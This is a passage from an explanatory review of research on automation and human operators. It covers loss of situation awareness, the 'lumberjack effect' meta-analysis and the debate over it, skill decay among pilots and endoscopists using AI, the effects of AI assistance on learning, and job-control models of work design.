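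In 1978 Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf showed that people remember words better when they produce them from a clue than when they read them. Choosing an action may similarly help people remember a situation. The parallel is loose, though, because Endsley and Kiris's participants remembered the facts well enough but had trouble understanding what those facts meant.

People can also lose track because they are attending to another task, as in the 1993 complacency experiment, or because the automation hides what is happening, as the Boeing 747's autopilot did when it compensated for a failed engine. Endsley and Kiris thought the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause in their own experiment. At work, all three causes can operate together, and accident reports rarely separate them.

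Automation doesn't always reduce awareness, however. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen, using ten levels of automation. Nobody could eliminate all the boxes, so participants needed a strategy as well as quick reactions. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the computer handed back full manual control for a minute at three random moments. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked participants what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next.

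*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports that participants dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped carry out their choices and left the strategy to them. But they recovered less well from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. Situation awareness nevertheless tended to be higher at higher levels of automation.

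Endsley's explanation is that automation gives people time to take in more information, but they stop using the time this way once they have other tasks. The complacency experiments support this, since their results also depended on whether people had competing tasks. If an employer automates a task so that the operator can take on three more, the operator is unlikely to stay well informed about the first.

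### Combining 18 experiments

Individual experiments gave conflicting results, so in 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected more automation to improve performance and reduce workload as long as it worked, but to make matters worse when it failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

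Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects in a usable form, so the team worked with rankings:

1. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation.
2. They ranked the same conditions by result, and gave two conditions the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant.
3. They calculated how well the two rankings agreed, using a measure called Kendall's tau. It is +1 if the rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other.
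4. They averaged the taus and tested whether the average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted.

To calculate tau, take every possible pair of conditions. Let A be the number of pairs in which the more automated condition has the higher result, D the number in which it has the lower one, T the number with tied results, and P the total. If no two conditions have the same degree of automation, then:

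τ = (A − D) / √(P(P − T))

Endsley and Kiris's experiment compared five levels of automation, which make ten pairs. If the more automated level does worse in seven pairs and the other three are ties, tau is −7/√70, or −.84. The meta-analysis reports the same figure for both situation awareness and return-to-manual performance in the experiment.

The averages over all the experiments were weaker:

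| Result | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | under .001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | .03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −.24 | .056 |

The benefit to routine performance is well supported, since only one of the 16 experiments showed an effect in the opposite direction. The evidence for harms to return-to-manual performance and situation awareness is weaker. A one-sided test is defensible when researchers have predicted the direction of an effect, but a two-sided test would roughly double the p-values, and neither harm would then be significant at the usual 5% level. The fall in workload narrowly misses that level even with the one-sided test.

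The rankings also leave out the size of each effect. A half-second delay and the loss of an aircraft would both count as worse performance. Because small experiments often fail to reach significance, the method produces many ties. These may hide real differences, so the true relationships could be stronger than these averages.

Another weakness of the result for situation awareness is that some of the experiments inferred poor awareness from errors, including failures to respond when the automation gave no alert, instead of asking participants directly about the situation. Using poor awareness to explain those same errors is circular. A better test is to measure awareness before the failure and see whether it predicts how well people take over. Endsley cites two studies that found such a correlation. One seems to be the experiment in *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller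 Situation Awareness*, where 72 people controlled simulated air traffic with different levels of a collision detection system.

Onnasch and colleagues wrote that their results "fairly conclusively confirm" the lumberjack effect. That is too strong for nine return-to-manual experiments, but the predicted direction is plausible, and most of the experiments that found a difference found it in that direction.

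### Where recovery starts to suffer

Many researchers had recommended a medium degree of automation, expecting it to bring most of the benefit while keeping the operator in the loop. The meta-analysis gave little support to that rule, because each increase in automation seemed to bring both a gain and a risk. But Onnasch and colleagues thought they had found a point where the risk grows sharply.

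They separately analysed six experiments comparing automation that only helps people understand a situation with automation that also helps them choose an action. The degree of automation had an average correlation of +.68 with routine performance and −.90 with performance after a return to manual control. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a machine takes over some of the choosing.

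The −.90 is less impressive than it looks, because most of the six experiments had no return-to-manual result. The figure apparently comes from just two, both by Manzey, Onnasch and Juliane Reichenbach. In one, the life-support experiment described in the previous section, Manzey and colleagues compared three aids. The simplest only diagnosed faults. Another also listed the actions needed, and the most automated carried them out once the participant agreed. When the aids stopped working, only the people who had used the most automated one had trouble going back to manual control.

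In that experiment, the damage began when the machine took over carrying out actions, one stage later than the boundary in the meta-analysis. Endsley and Kaber's finding about recovery also concerns carrying out actions. Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping operators involved to some extent in both choosing actions and carrying them out. This advice covers both possibilities and has better support than the exact boundary.

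### When more automation is worth the risk

An organisation that accepts the lumberjack effect still has to decide how much to automate. That depends on how rare failures are and how much they cost. Suppose each case costs the following, in any unit that covers time, money and harm:

| | Routine case | Case where the automation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Low automation | 10 | 100 |
| High automation | 6 | 1,000 |

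If p is the share of cases in which the automation fails, the average costs are:

Low automation: 10(1 − p) + 100p

High automation: 6(1 − p) + 1,000p

High automation saves 4 on each routine case but costs an extra 900 on each failure. It is therefore cheaper only if 4(1 − p) is more than 900p, where p is the probability of failure, so p must be below 4/904, or 1 in 226.

| Failure rate | Average cost, low automation | Average cost, high automation |
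|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 11.80 | 25.88 |
| 1 in 226 | 10.40 | 10.40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.09 | 6.99 |

Highly automated systems can thus be the right choice even if operators handle failures ten times as badly. Anything that helps operators recover from failures makes high automation easier to justify. If better training or displays reduce the loss from a failure under high automation from 1,000 to 500, the break-even failure rate rises from 1 in 226 cases to 1 in 101.

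The organisation also needs to know the failure rate, and a short trial won't establish it. If failures occur independently, it takes 676 consecutive cases without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 226. After a pilot of 100 cases without a failure, the true rate could still be several times that.

The meta-analysis contains only rankings, so a designer can't use it to estimate the harm from a failure for such a calculation. A designer can learn from it that recovery probably gets worse with more automation, but not whether a failure will do twice or ten times as much harm.

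### A null result from nuclear control rooms

Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, counted only four with other participants, and only two of those gave professionals tasks from their own jobs, one with air traffic controllers and one with airline pilots. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex plants are fundamentally different from laboratory tasks, so results from students with a few hours' training may not apply to such plants.

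They also doubted that anyone can rank the automation in a complex workplace by level. Several airlines had policies defining levels of automation for their pilots, but dropped the rigid definitions after finding that pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, in combinations that don't fit a single scale.

The two experiments with professionals are less reassuring than their rankings suggest. The controllers Metzger and Parasuraman tested in 2005 tended to do worse with an unreliable aid, but the difference wasn't significant (p = .14), so the ranking method recorded no effect. The pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft, using an aid that either only located the ice or also recommended what to do. As Manzey and colleagues recount, both aids helped when they were accurate. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and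 accuracy mattered more with the aid that recommended an action. The meta-analysis left this out of its return-to-manual results because the pilots were following bad advice, not taking over from a system that had stopped.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested eight crews of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews ran test procedures on a pressure relief system, either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. In each scenario, a valve stuck. More automation made no measurable difference to workload or to how well the crews dealt with the fault. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

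### Whether it was a fair test

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of the four researchers had worked on the meta-analysis. Their main objection was that the automation in the experiment never failed. A valve in the plant stuck, but the procedure system kept working. A system that helps crews manage faults could well improve their performance if it is still running when a fault occurs. To test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters would have had to make the procedure system shut down, recommend a wrong step or fail to report something critical.

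Wickens and colleagues had four other objections:

- **Awareness.** The crews rated how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- **Opinions.** The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
- **Sample size.** Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in how they handled the fault.
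- **Routine work.** The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it couldn't show whether gains there came with losses elsewhere.

The objection about sample size is serious. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.15 times the standard deviation of the differences across crews. That is a very large effect, and the experiment could easily have missed one half as big. But a small sample doesn't explain why situation awareness rose significantly. That result is open to doubt because the crews answered the awareness questions after each scenario had ended, when they may already have worked out what had happened.

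In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and stood by their conclusion. They again cautioned designers about the lack of evidence from complex work. They saw no reason to dismiss null results as uninformative, and suspected that any lumberjack effect outside the laboratory is trivially small.

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) later challenged the definition behind the main objection. They argue that researchers define automation failure too narrowly, and use three aviation incidents to show what the definition leaves out. An automatic system can run exactly as designed and still do the wrong thing because a sensor has given it false data. The Royal Majesty's autopilot did much the same.

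Endsley accepts that the stuck valve represents many real failures, though she agrees with Wickens and colleagues on the other four points. She adds that the crews met a stuck valve in every scenario, so by the second one they were probably expecting trouble. They also had no competing tasks.

A useful test is whether the automation's output became wrong or unavailable, whatever the cause. On the Royal Majesty the output was wrong because the autopilot was steering by false positions. In the nuclear experiment the procedure system apparently remained available and correct. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that automated procedures don't make crews worse at handling faults in the plant, but only weak evidence about what would happen if the procedures themselves were wrong.

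Endsley cites a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and classes 58% of them as out-of-the-loop or awareness problems. These cases show that experienced crews also lose track of what the system is doing in real flights, but not that the risk rises with the degree of automation, because accident records leave out successful takeovers.

### Newer evidence from driving

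Researchers have collected far more data on partly automated cars than on control rooms. These cars steer and control their own speed in some conditions, but the driver has to keep watching and be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads.

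When the automation was on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, such as use a phone, which is bad for safety. Yet their mental workload didn't differ significantly from manual driving, possibly because supervising the car while doing something else takes about as much effort as driving it.

These results support the part of the explanation for the out-of-the-loop problem that says attention moves away from an automated task, but they don't test the rest. Vasta and Biondi compared only two degrees of automation and excluded studies that looked solely at takeovers, so their analysis doesn't cover how well drivers recovered when the system failed. The wider driving literature also covers a narrow range of failures. A review of 164 studies found only two in which the trouble began elsewhere in the system and spread to the automation.

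None of the experiments in this dispute involved an AI agent that plans its own work. The mechanism should still apply, because someone who hands a whole task to an agent also hands over the planning and the decisions. But the harm will often be limited to lost time, because a programmer whose agent gets stuck can usually spend an hour reading what it did.

### What would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would use professionals doing their own jobs with at least two degrees of automation in the same system. Researchers would measure routine performance and, before anything went wrong, ask the operators about the current state of the process. The automation would then stop or give a wrong output, without warning, while the operators had other work to do. A separate group would face an equipment fault with the automation still working, so that researchers could compare the two kinds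 of failure.

A crew can be surprised only once. After the first failure it will be on guard, so each crew can supply only one useful result, and researchers need different crews for each degree of automation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, they would need about 64 crews in each. With three operators to a crew, that is 384 licensed operators for a single comparison. Even a large difference, of 0.8 standard deviations, would take about 52 crews in total.

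No single laboratory is likely to recruit that many participants. But nuclear operators already train on simulators, so plants could add one unannounced automation failure to a regular training session and pool the results over several years. Researchers could then use Bayesian statistics to distinguish evidence that automation has no effect from a lack of evidence that it has one.

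## How skills fade or are never learned

Besides losing their mental picture of a process, operators can lose the skill to run it. Deskilling, the loss of skill in a job or workforce, can happen in three ways. People may lose a skill through lack of use, which is called skill decay. Newcomers may never learn it because the machine now handles the cases people used to learn from. Or the employer may remove the skilled task from the job.

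| Process | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Skill decay | The same people do the task without the machine before and after a period of disuse, and get worse compared with similar people who kept practising |
| Failure to acquire | Learners practise with or without the machine, at random, and then everyone takes a test without it, preferably after a delay |
| Removal of skilled tasks | Records of what the job involved, and who did the work, before and after the change |

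A single test can't distinguish a skill that has faded from one that was never learned. A radiologist who reads scans poorly without AI could be in either position. The difference matters to an employer because a refresher course won't help someone who never learned the skill.

### How fast unused skills decay

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who learned a skill and then stopped using it. Average performance was 0.01 standard deviations lower when people were tested immediately after training, and 1.4 standard deviations lower after more than a year without using the skill. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person after more than a year does worse than about 92% of people did at the end of training.

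Losses were larger for cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, than for physical ones. Accuracy declined more than speed. Losses were also larger for artificial tasks, such as learning a maze, than for natural ones, such as typing or flying on instruments. Since 88% of the results came from laboratories, the figure of −1.4 may well overstate how much skill people lose at work.

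A later meta-analysis of workplace training, Wang's *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (2010), supports that suspicion. It found an average loss of only −0.38 across 111 results. For periods longer than a day, the averages ranged from −0.24 to −0.84, with no clear linear relationship to the length of disuse. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which collected 1,344 effect sizes, reports that most studies in the earlier reviews covered short intervals, so there is also less evidence on long gaps than the headline figures suggest.

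These figures also apply better to newly trained people than to veterans. Arthur and colleagues report that the best protection against decay seems to be overlearning, which means practising a task after one can already do it. Participants in a typical experiment stop training once they reach a set standard, whereas an airline captain has practised far beyond that point.

Watching a machine do a task isn't complete disuse. Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people rehearsed the skill mentally, because they counted rehearsal as practice. An operator who predicts each move of an automatic controller is rehearsing, and so could lose much less skill than someone in the same job whose attention is elsewhere.

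### What airline pilots kept and lost

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). They switched off the autopilot, so the pilots had to steer by hand, following the flight director, a display that shows where to point the aircraft. They then switched off the flight director too, so the pilots had to work out what to do from raw instrument readings. The Flight Safety Foundation describes the study's measure as the percentage of tasks with at least one significant error, such as straying from the correct speed, altitude or course.

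Pilots scanned their instruments and handled the controls well, even if they said they rarely practised. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

This pattern matches the meta-analysis, in which cognitive skills decayed more than physical ones, but goes against Bainbridge's prediction that fine manual control would suffer most. However, the researchers had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so the study shows what working pilots find difficult but not whether they were once better at it. Some may have flown with map displays for so long that they never became good at navigating without them.

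Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots' cognitive skills may depend on how actively engaged they stay while the automation is flying, which would make sense if following along counts as practice. If they are right, an airline can't judge its pilots' skills from hours in the cockpit, or from a test of hand-flying alone.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known study of AI and skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Doctors judge its quality by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves.

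Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked back at records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined at random whether the AI was on or off. They compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the change with those from the three months after it. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after it introduced the AI, to give doctors time to get used to it.

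| | Before AI | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The third column gives a reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same AI system raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If patients and doctors had stayed the same, examinations with the AI on should have found adenomas in about 34% of patients. They found them in only 25.3%, below the old unaided rate. Either the doctors were searching less carefully even with the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

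The mix of patients probably did change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for age and sex can't remove every difference between the two groups, and for 37% of the patients the records didn't give a reason for the examination. Doctors may also have rushed because the centres were busier, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.

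Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, in which unusually high scores tend to be followed by scores closer to the average. The rate fell by 12.1 points at the centre where it started highest, at 39.7%, and by much less at the two centres where it started below 23%.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't look like skill decay. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They also did nearly half of the later examinations without AI, so they never stopped practising. They are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when they had to decide without AI. That would be closer to automation complacency that persists once the AI is off, and it might be much easier to reverse than a lost skill.

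The study drew several published letters. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried that AI teaches doctors to look for the machine's marks rather than for growths, and cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was on. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori agreed that the loss might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, a type of growth that is harder to detect and that their study hadn't counted. They described their work as generating a hypothesis rather than settling one. They also compared their findings with aviation, citing a 2016 study as evidence that automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. But Casner and colleagues found that pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, which makes the comparison less secure.

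### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In a trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no lasting loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

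| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their apparent gain afterwards disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination, because some doctors with low rates did few of the later examinations. There is no clear sign that the less experienced doctors learned from the AI or lost skill by using it.

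The trial found no significant change among experienced doctors, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so it can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also made no measurable difference to these doctors while it was on. Perhaps they paid it little attention and so had little chance to become dependent on it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results disagree because the Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI during the same months, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it entirely before their final phase. Any loss of skill might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI.

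A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a single centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so examinations with and without it ran side by side for three years, much as in Poland. Unaided detection did not decline, and the doctors who were already good at it kept improving. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, called this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues reply that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

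One study found a decline and two found none, so AI may still weaken unaided detection in some clinics, but nobody has shown that it generally does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, treats the Polish result as only an early signal because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison. A better trial would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test all of them without it on similar patients.

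### Learning a skill with AI help

Experiments on learning are easier to run, because researchers can start with people who don't yet have the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to do two short tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

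The AI group scored about 50% and the others about 65%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code.

Participants seem to have learned partly by making mistakes. The typical participant without AI had to resolve three errors, while the typical participant with AI ran into one. Participants who retyped the assistant's code instead of pasting it took longer but didn't score higher on the quiz, so spending more time on the code wasn't enough.

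Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
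| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Participants in the top three groups did at least as well as the average person without AI. But the groups are very small, and people chose their own way of working, so the programmers who asked about concepts may be the ones who would have learned more anyway.

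The experiment lasted about an hour, with the quiz straight afterwards, and nobody needed Trio for their job, so it can't show what happens over a year of real work. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to impair learning more than a chat assistant does, since agents require less of the user. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also had difficulty getting a comparison group, because in two pilot studies between a quarter and a third of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway.

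*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) brings together other controlled studies, including experiments by Bastani et al., Kumar et al., Liu et al., Contractor and Reyes, and Barcaui. The studies' results differ widely.

| Experiment | What the AI did | Later performance without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani: about 1,000 school students, mathematics | Gave answers | 17% lower than students without AI |
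| Bastani: same experiment, another group | Gave hints | No detectable difference |
| Kumar: 968 people practising empathic communication | Assessed their attempts and guided them | Improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures |
| Contractor and Reyes: 211 people | Whatever they asked | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| Liu: 1,222 people in several trials | Whatever they asked | About 0.42 standard deviations lower |
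| Barcaui: 120 students, surprise test after 45 days | Whatever they asked | 11 percentage points lower |

The mathematics experiment is especially useful because the researchers randomly assigned the kind of help each student got. Both versions used the same model and raised practice scores, by 48% with answers and 127% with hints, but only the students who got answers did worse in the exam. An employer or software company can therefore change how much people learn without changing the model.

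In the last three experiments, people could use the AI as they liked. Contractor and Reyes found the largest gains among those who asked for explanations, and Liu's team found that the harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions. These patterns agree with Shen and Tamkin's, but they have the same weakness, because participants chose which kind of help to ask for.

In Fan's explanation, learning depends on who does the thinking. Retrieving a fact, noticing a mistake and correcting it take effort, and that effort is part of how people learn. If the AI does these things, the learner misses the practice. But more effort isn't always better, because a beginner who has no idea what is wrong can't learn much from being asked to think about it. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, the odds that students revised their work were about three times as high with direct feedback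 as with only prompts to reflect.

### When the skilled task leaves the job

Taking skilled tasks out of junior jobs can also prevent new staff from learning those skills. Suppose a law firm has AI do the first review of every contract, which used to be a trainee's job. The senior lawyers still know how to spot a bad clause, and the firm's work may improve. But when the firm needs new senior lawyers ten years later, the candidates will never have reviewed a contract from scratch.

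Fan cites several economic models of this problem, along with early evidence that companies adopting AI have hired fewer junior staff. Hiring figures show that fewer people are getting the practice, but it will take years to find out whether the remaining juniors learn less or whether senior staff will run short.

Ordinary company data won't give much warning of skill loss, because they record how much people produce with AI, which can rise while unaided ability falls. Something similar seems to have happened on an online learning platform, where Rismanchian and colleagues studied 3.2 million interactions. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones.

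### What people say about their own skills

Surveys are a poor substitute for these tests. Shen and Tamkin cite one by Gerlich, in which people who used AI frequently tended to be worse at critical thinking, but it can't show whether AI use caused the difference. They also cite one by Lee and colleagues, in which office workers reported putting less effort into thinking when they used generative AI. That survey doesn't measure skill, since people can put less effort into a task and still be able to do it alone.

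People also misjudge how much they know. The AI users in Shen and Tamkin's study reported less learning than the other group reported, which was accurate, and some said they felt "lazy". Yet they rated the quiz about as difficult as the other group did, despite scoring 15 points lower. The airline pilots underestimated their skill if they took their lack of practice as a sign that they could no longer fly by hand. An employer who wants to know whether staff have lost a skill has to watch them do the task without the machine.

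### Which skills people can afford to lose

A lower score without the tool doesn't prove that anyone is worse off. Few people can calculate a square root by hand, and it rarely matters. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argue that what looks like deskilling may be "skill reallocation". When AI reliably spots growths, doctors can give more attention to exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about what they find. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

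That condition can be made more precise. Let a be the share of cases in which the tool isn't available, and U the fall in the person's success rate when working alone. Let e be the tool's error rate when it is available, and S the fall in the share of its errors that the person catches. The loss of skill then causes this many extra failures per case:

H = aU + (1 − a)eS

Suppose that losing a skill lowers a person's unaided success rate by 50 percentage points and the share of errors they catch by 40 points:

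| Tool | Cases without it | Error rate | Extra failures per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 0.1% | Practically zero | 5 |
| AI system that is nearly always available | 0.1% | 2% | 85 |
| The same AI system, often unavailable | 20% | 2% | 1,064 |

If the AI system prevents 300 failures in every 10,000 cases, it is still worth having in the second row but not in the third. A backup system can reduce the number of cases when people have to work alone, but it does not reduce the errors that nobody recognises, which account for most of the harm in the second row.

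van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine with calculators and autopilots, but these are very different cases. A calculator almost never needs its user to take over. An autopilot sometimes does, and a pilot who can't keep track of the aircraft's position without a map may not notice when the map is wrong. The officers of the Royal Majesty had a good deal of use for that skill.

In colonoscopy, doctors need some of their skill even when the AI is working. Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that current systems don't warn doctors who withdraw the camera too fast or leave part of the bowel unexamined, and AI can't mark a growth that never appears on the screen. Even a clinic that always uses AI could therefore miss more growths if its doctors stopped searching properly.

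It is unclear whether patients in Poland were harmed. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination, but they were too rare for the study to detect a modest change. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that higher adenoma detection is associated with fewer later cancers, but that many of the extra growths found with AI are very small, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI prevents cancer. A fall in detection may likewise do less harm than it appears to if the growths doctors miss are mostly tiny.

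A large analysis of American health records points towards an overall benefit from AI in colonoscopy. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*, doctors found more adenomas in 2022–2025, when clinics were adopting AI, than in 2015–2019, and fewer patients developed cancer between examinations. The analysis compares two periods rather than patients with and without AI, so other changes could explain the difference. Still, the results suggest that any loss of unaided skill hasn't outweighed the improvements, whatever caused them.

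For programmers, how much skill loss matters depends on which part of the skill they lose. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because anyone can fix a syntax error by asking an AI or searching the web. But programmers still need to be able to find faults as long as a person has to decide whether the AI's code is safe to use. Better AI systems make fewer mistakes and can find many of their own, but the faults that remain are likely to be harder to spot, and a programmer who has always left debugging to the AI is poorly prepared to find them.

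## Job control and the quality of the operator's work

Handling faults is often the part of an operator's job that allows the most discretion, so a company that gives this task to a machine or a specialist also changes what the job is like. Work psychologists studied such changes long before computers reached the factory floor. Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, described how mechanisation changed the work of British coal miners. Bamforth had been a miner himself, according to Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*.

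Under the older method, a few miners worked a short stretch of coal together. They did the whole job, from cutting to loading, and settled among themselves who did what. Mechanised "longwall" mining ran a conveyor along a much longer face and divided the work between shifts. One shift cut the coal, another moved the equipment forward, and another loaded. If the coal was badly cut, the loaders had to cope with it after the cutters had gone home. Trist and Bamforth argued that both safety and output had depended on the small groups that the new method broke up.

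Sociotechnical design grew out of this argument. If engineers choose the machinery first and managers then fit people around it, the machinery may well produce less than it could.

The conveyor did not require such a rigid division of labour. Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Socio technical approach*, went on to study pits in Durham with different levels of mechanisation. Some longwall faces there had much the same equipment as conventional ones but were worked by "composite" teams, whose members could do every task, swapped shifts, carried on from wherever the last shift had stopped, and divided their pay equally. The composite teams produced more coal and missed fewer shifts than conventional teams. The closest comparisons covered only a few coalfaces, so differences between the crews could explain some of the gap in output and attendance.

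### High demands and little control

In 1979 Robert Karasek proposed a model of why some jobs make people ill. It classifies jobs by their demands and by "decision latitude", which combines a worker's authority to make decisions with the variety of the work.

| | Little control | Much control |
|---|---|---|
| **High demands** | High-strain job, with the greatest risk to health | Active job, in which people learn and develop |
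| **Low demands** | Passive job, in which abilities decline | Quiet job, with little stress but little growth |

The clerk who approves 400 AI decisions a day at the software's pace has a high-strain job. A control-room operator's job is harder to classify. It is passive on a quiet shift, but the demands rise sharply when the automation fails, and an operator who is out of practice has little real control over the plant. Such a job could combine the disadvantages of passive and high-strain jobs, although Karasek's model doesn't deal with jobs that switch between the two.

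Karasek also claimed that demands and control interact. Suppose high demands add 10 points to a person's score on a strain questionnaire when control is low. If demands and control have separate effects, high demands also add 10 points when control is high, though people with more control start from a lower score. If control acts as a buffer, high demands add less, perhaps 4 points. An employer who believed this might raise everyone's workload and try to offset the strain by giving people more say over how they work.

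The evidence for separate effects of job demands and control is much stronger than the evidence that control buffers the effect of demands. Margot van der Doef and Stan Maes reviewed 20 years of research in 1999, and Jan Häusser and colleagues reviewed the following decade in 2010. Both reviews found that people with high demands and little control tend to report worse well-being, but neither found consistent evidence of an interaction between demands and control. Even the separate effects looked weaker in some studies that followed people over time, so part of the link may exist because unhappy people judge their jobs more harshly.

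Buffers are also hard to detect. Suppose a study has four equal groups, one for each box of the table, and more control halves the harm from high demands. The researchers would need about nine times as many people to detect that halving as to detect the harm itself. How researchers measure control also matters. In 1996 Toby Wall and colleagues found a buffer among 1,451 manufacturing workers when they asked specifically about control over the work, but not when they used a broader measure of decision latitude. The case for giving people more control doesn't depend on the buffer, which may exist but is too uncertain for an employer to rely on when setting workloads.

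### Letting operators fix the machines

In *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990) had already tested what happens when operators get more control over computer-controlled assembly machines. Under the usual arrangement, specialist control, operators ran and monitored the machines and left problems to engineers or other specialists. The researchers followed operators who moved to operator control, under which they dealt with most problems themselves.

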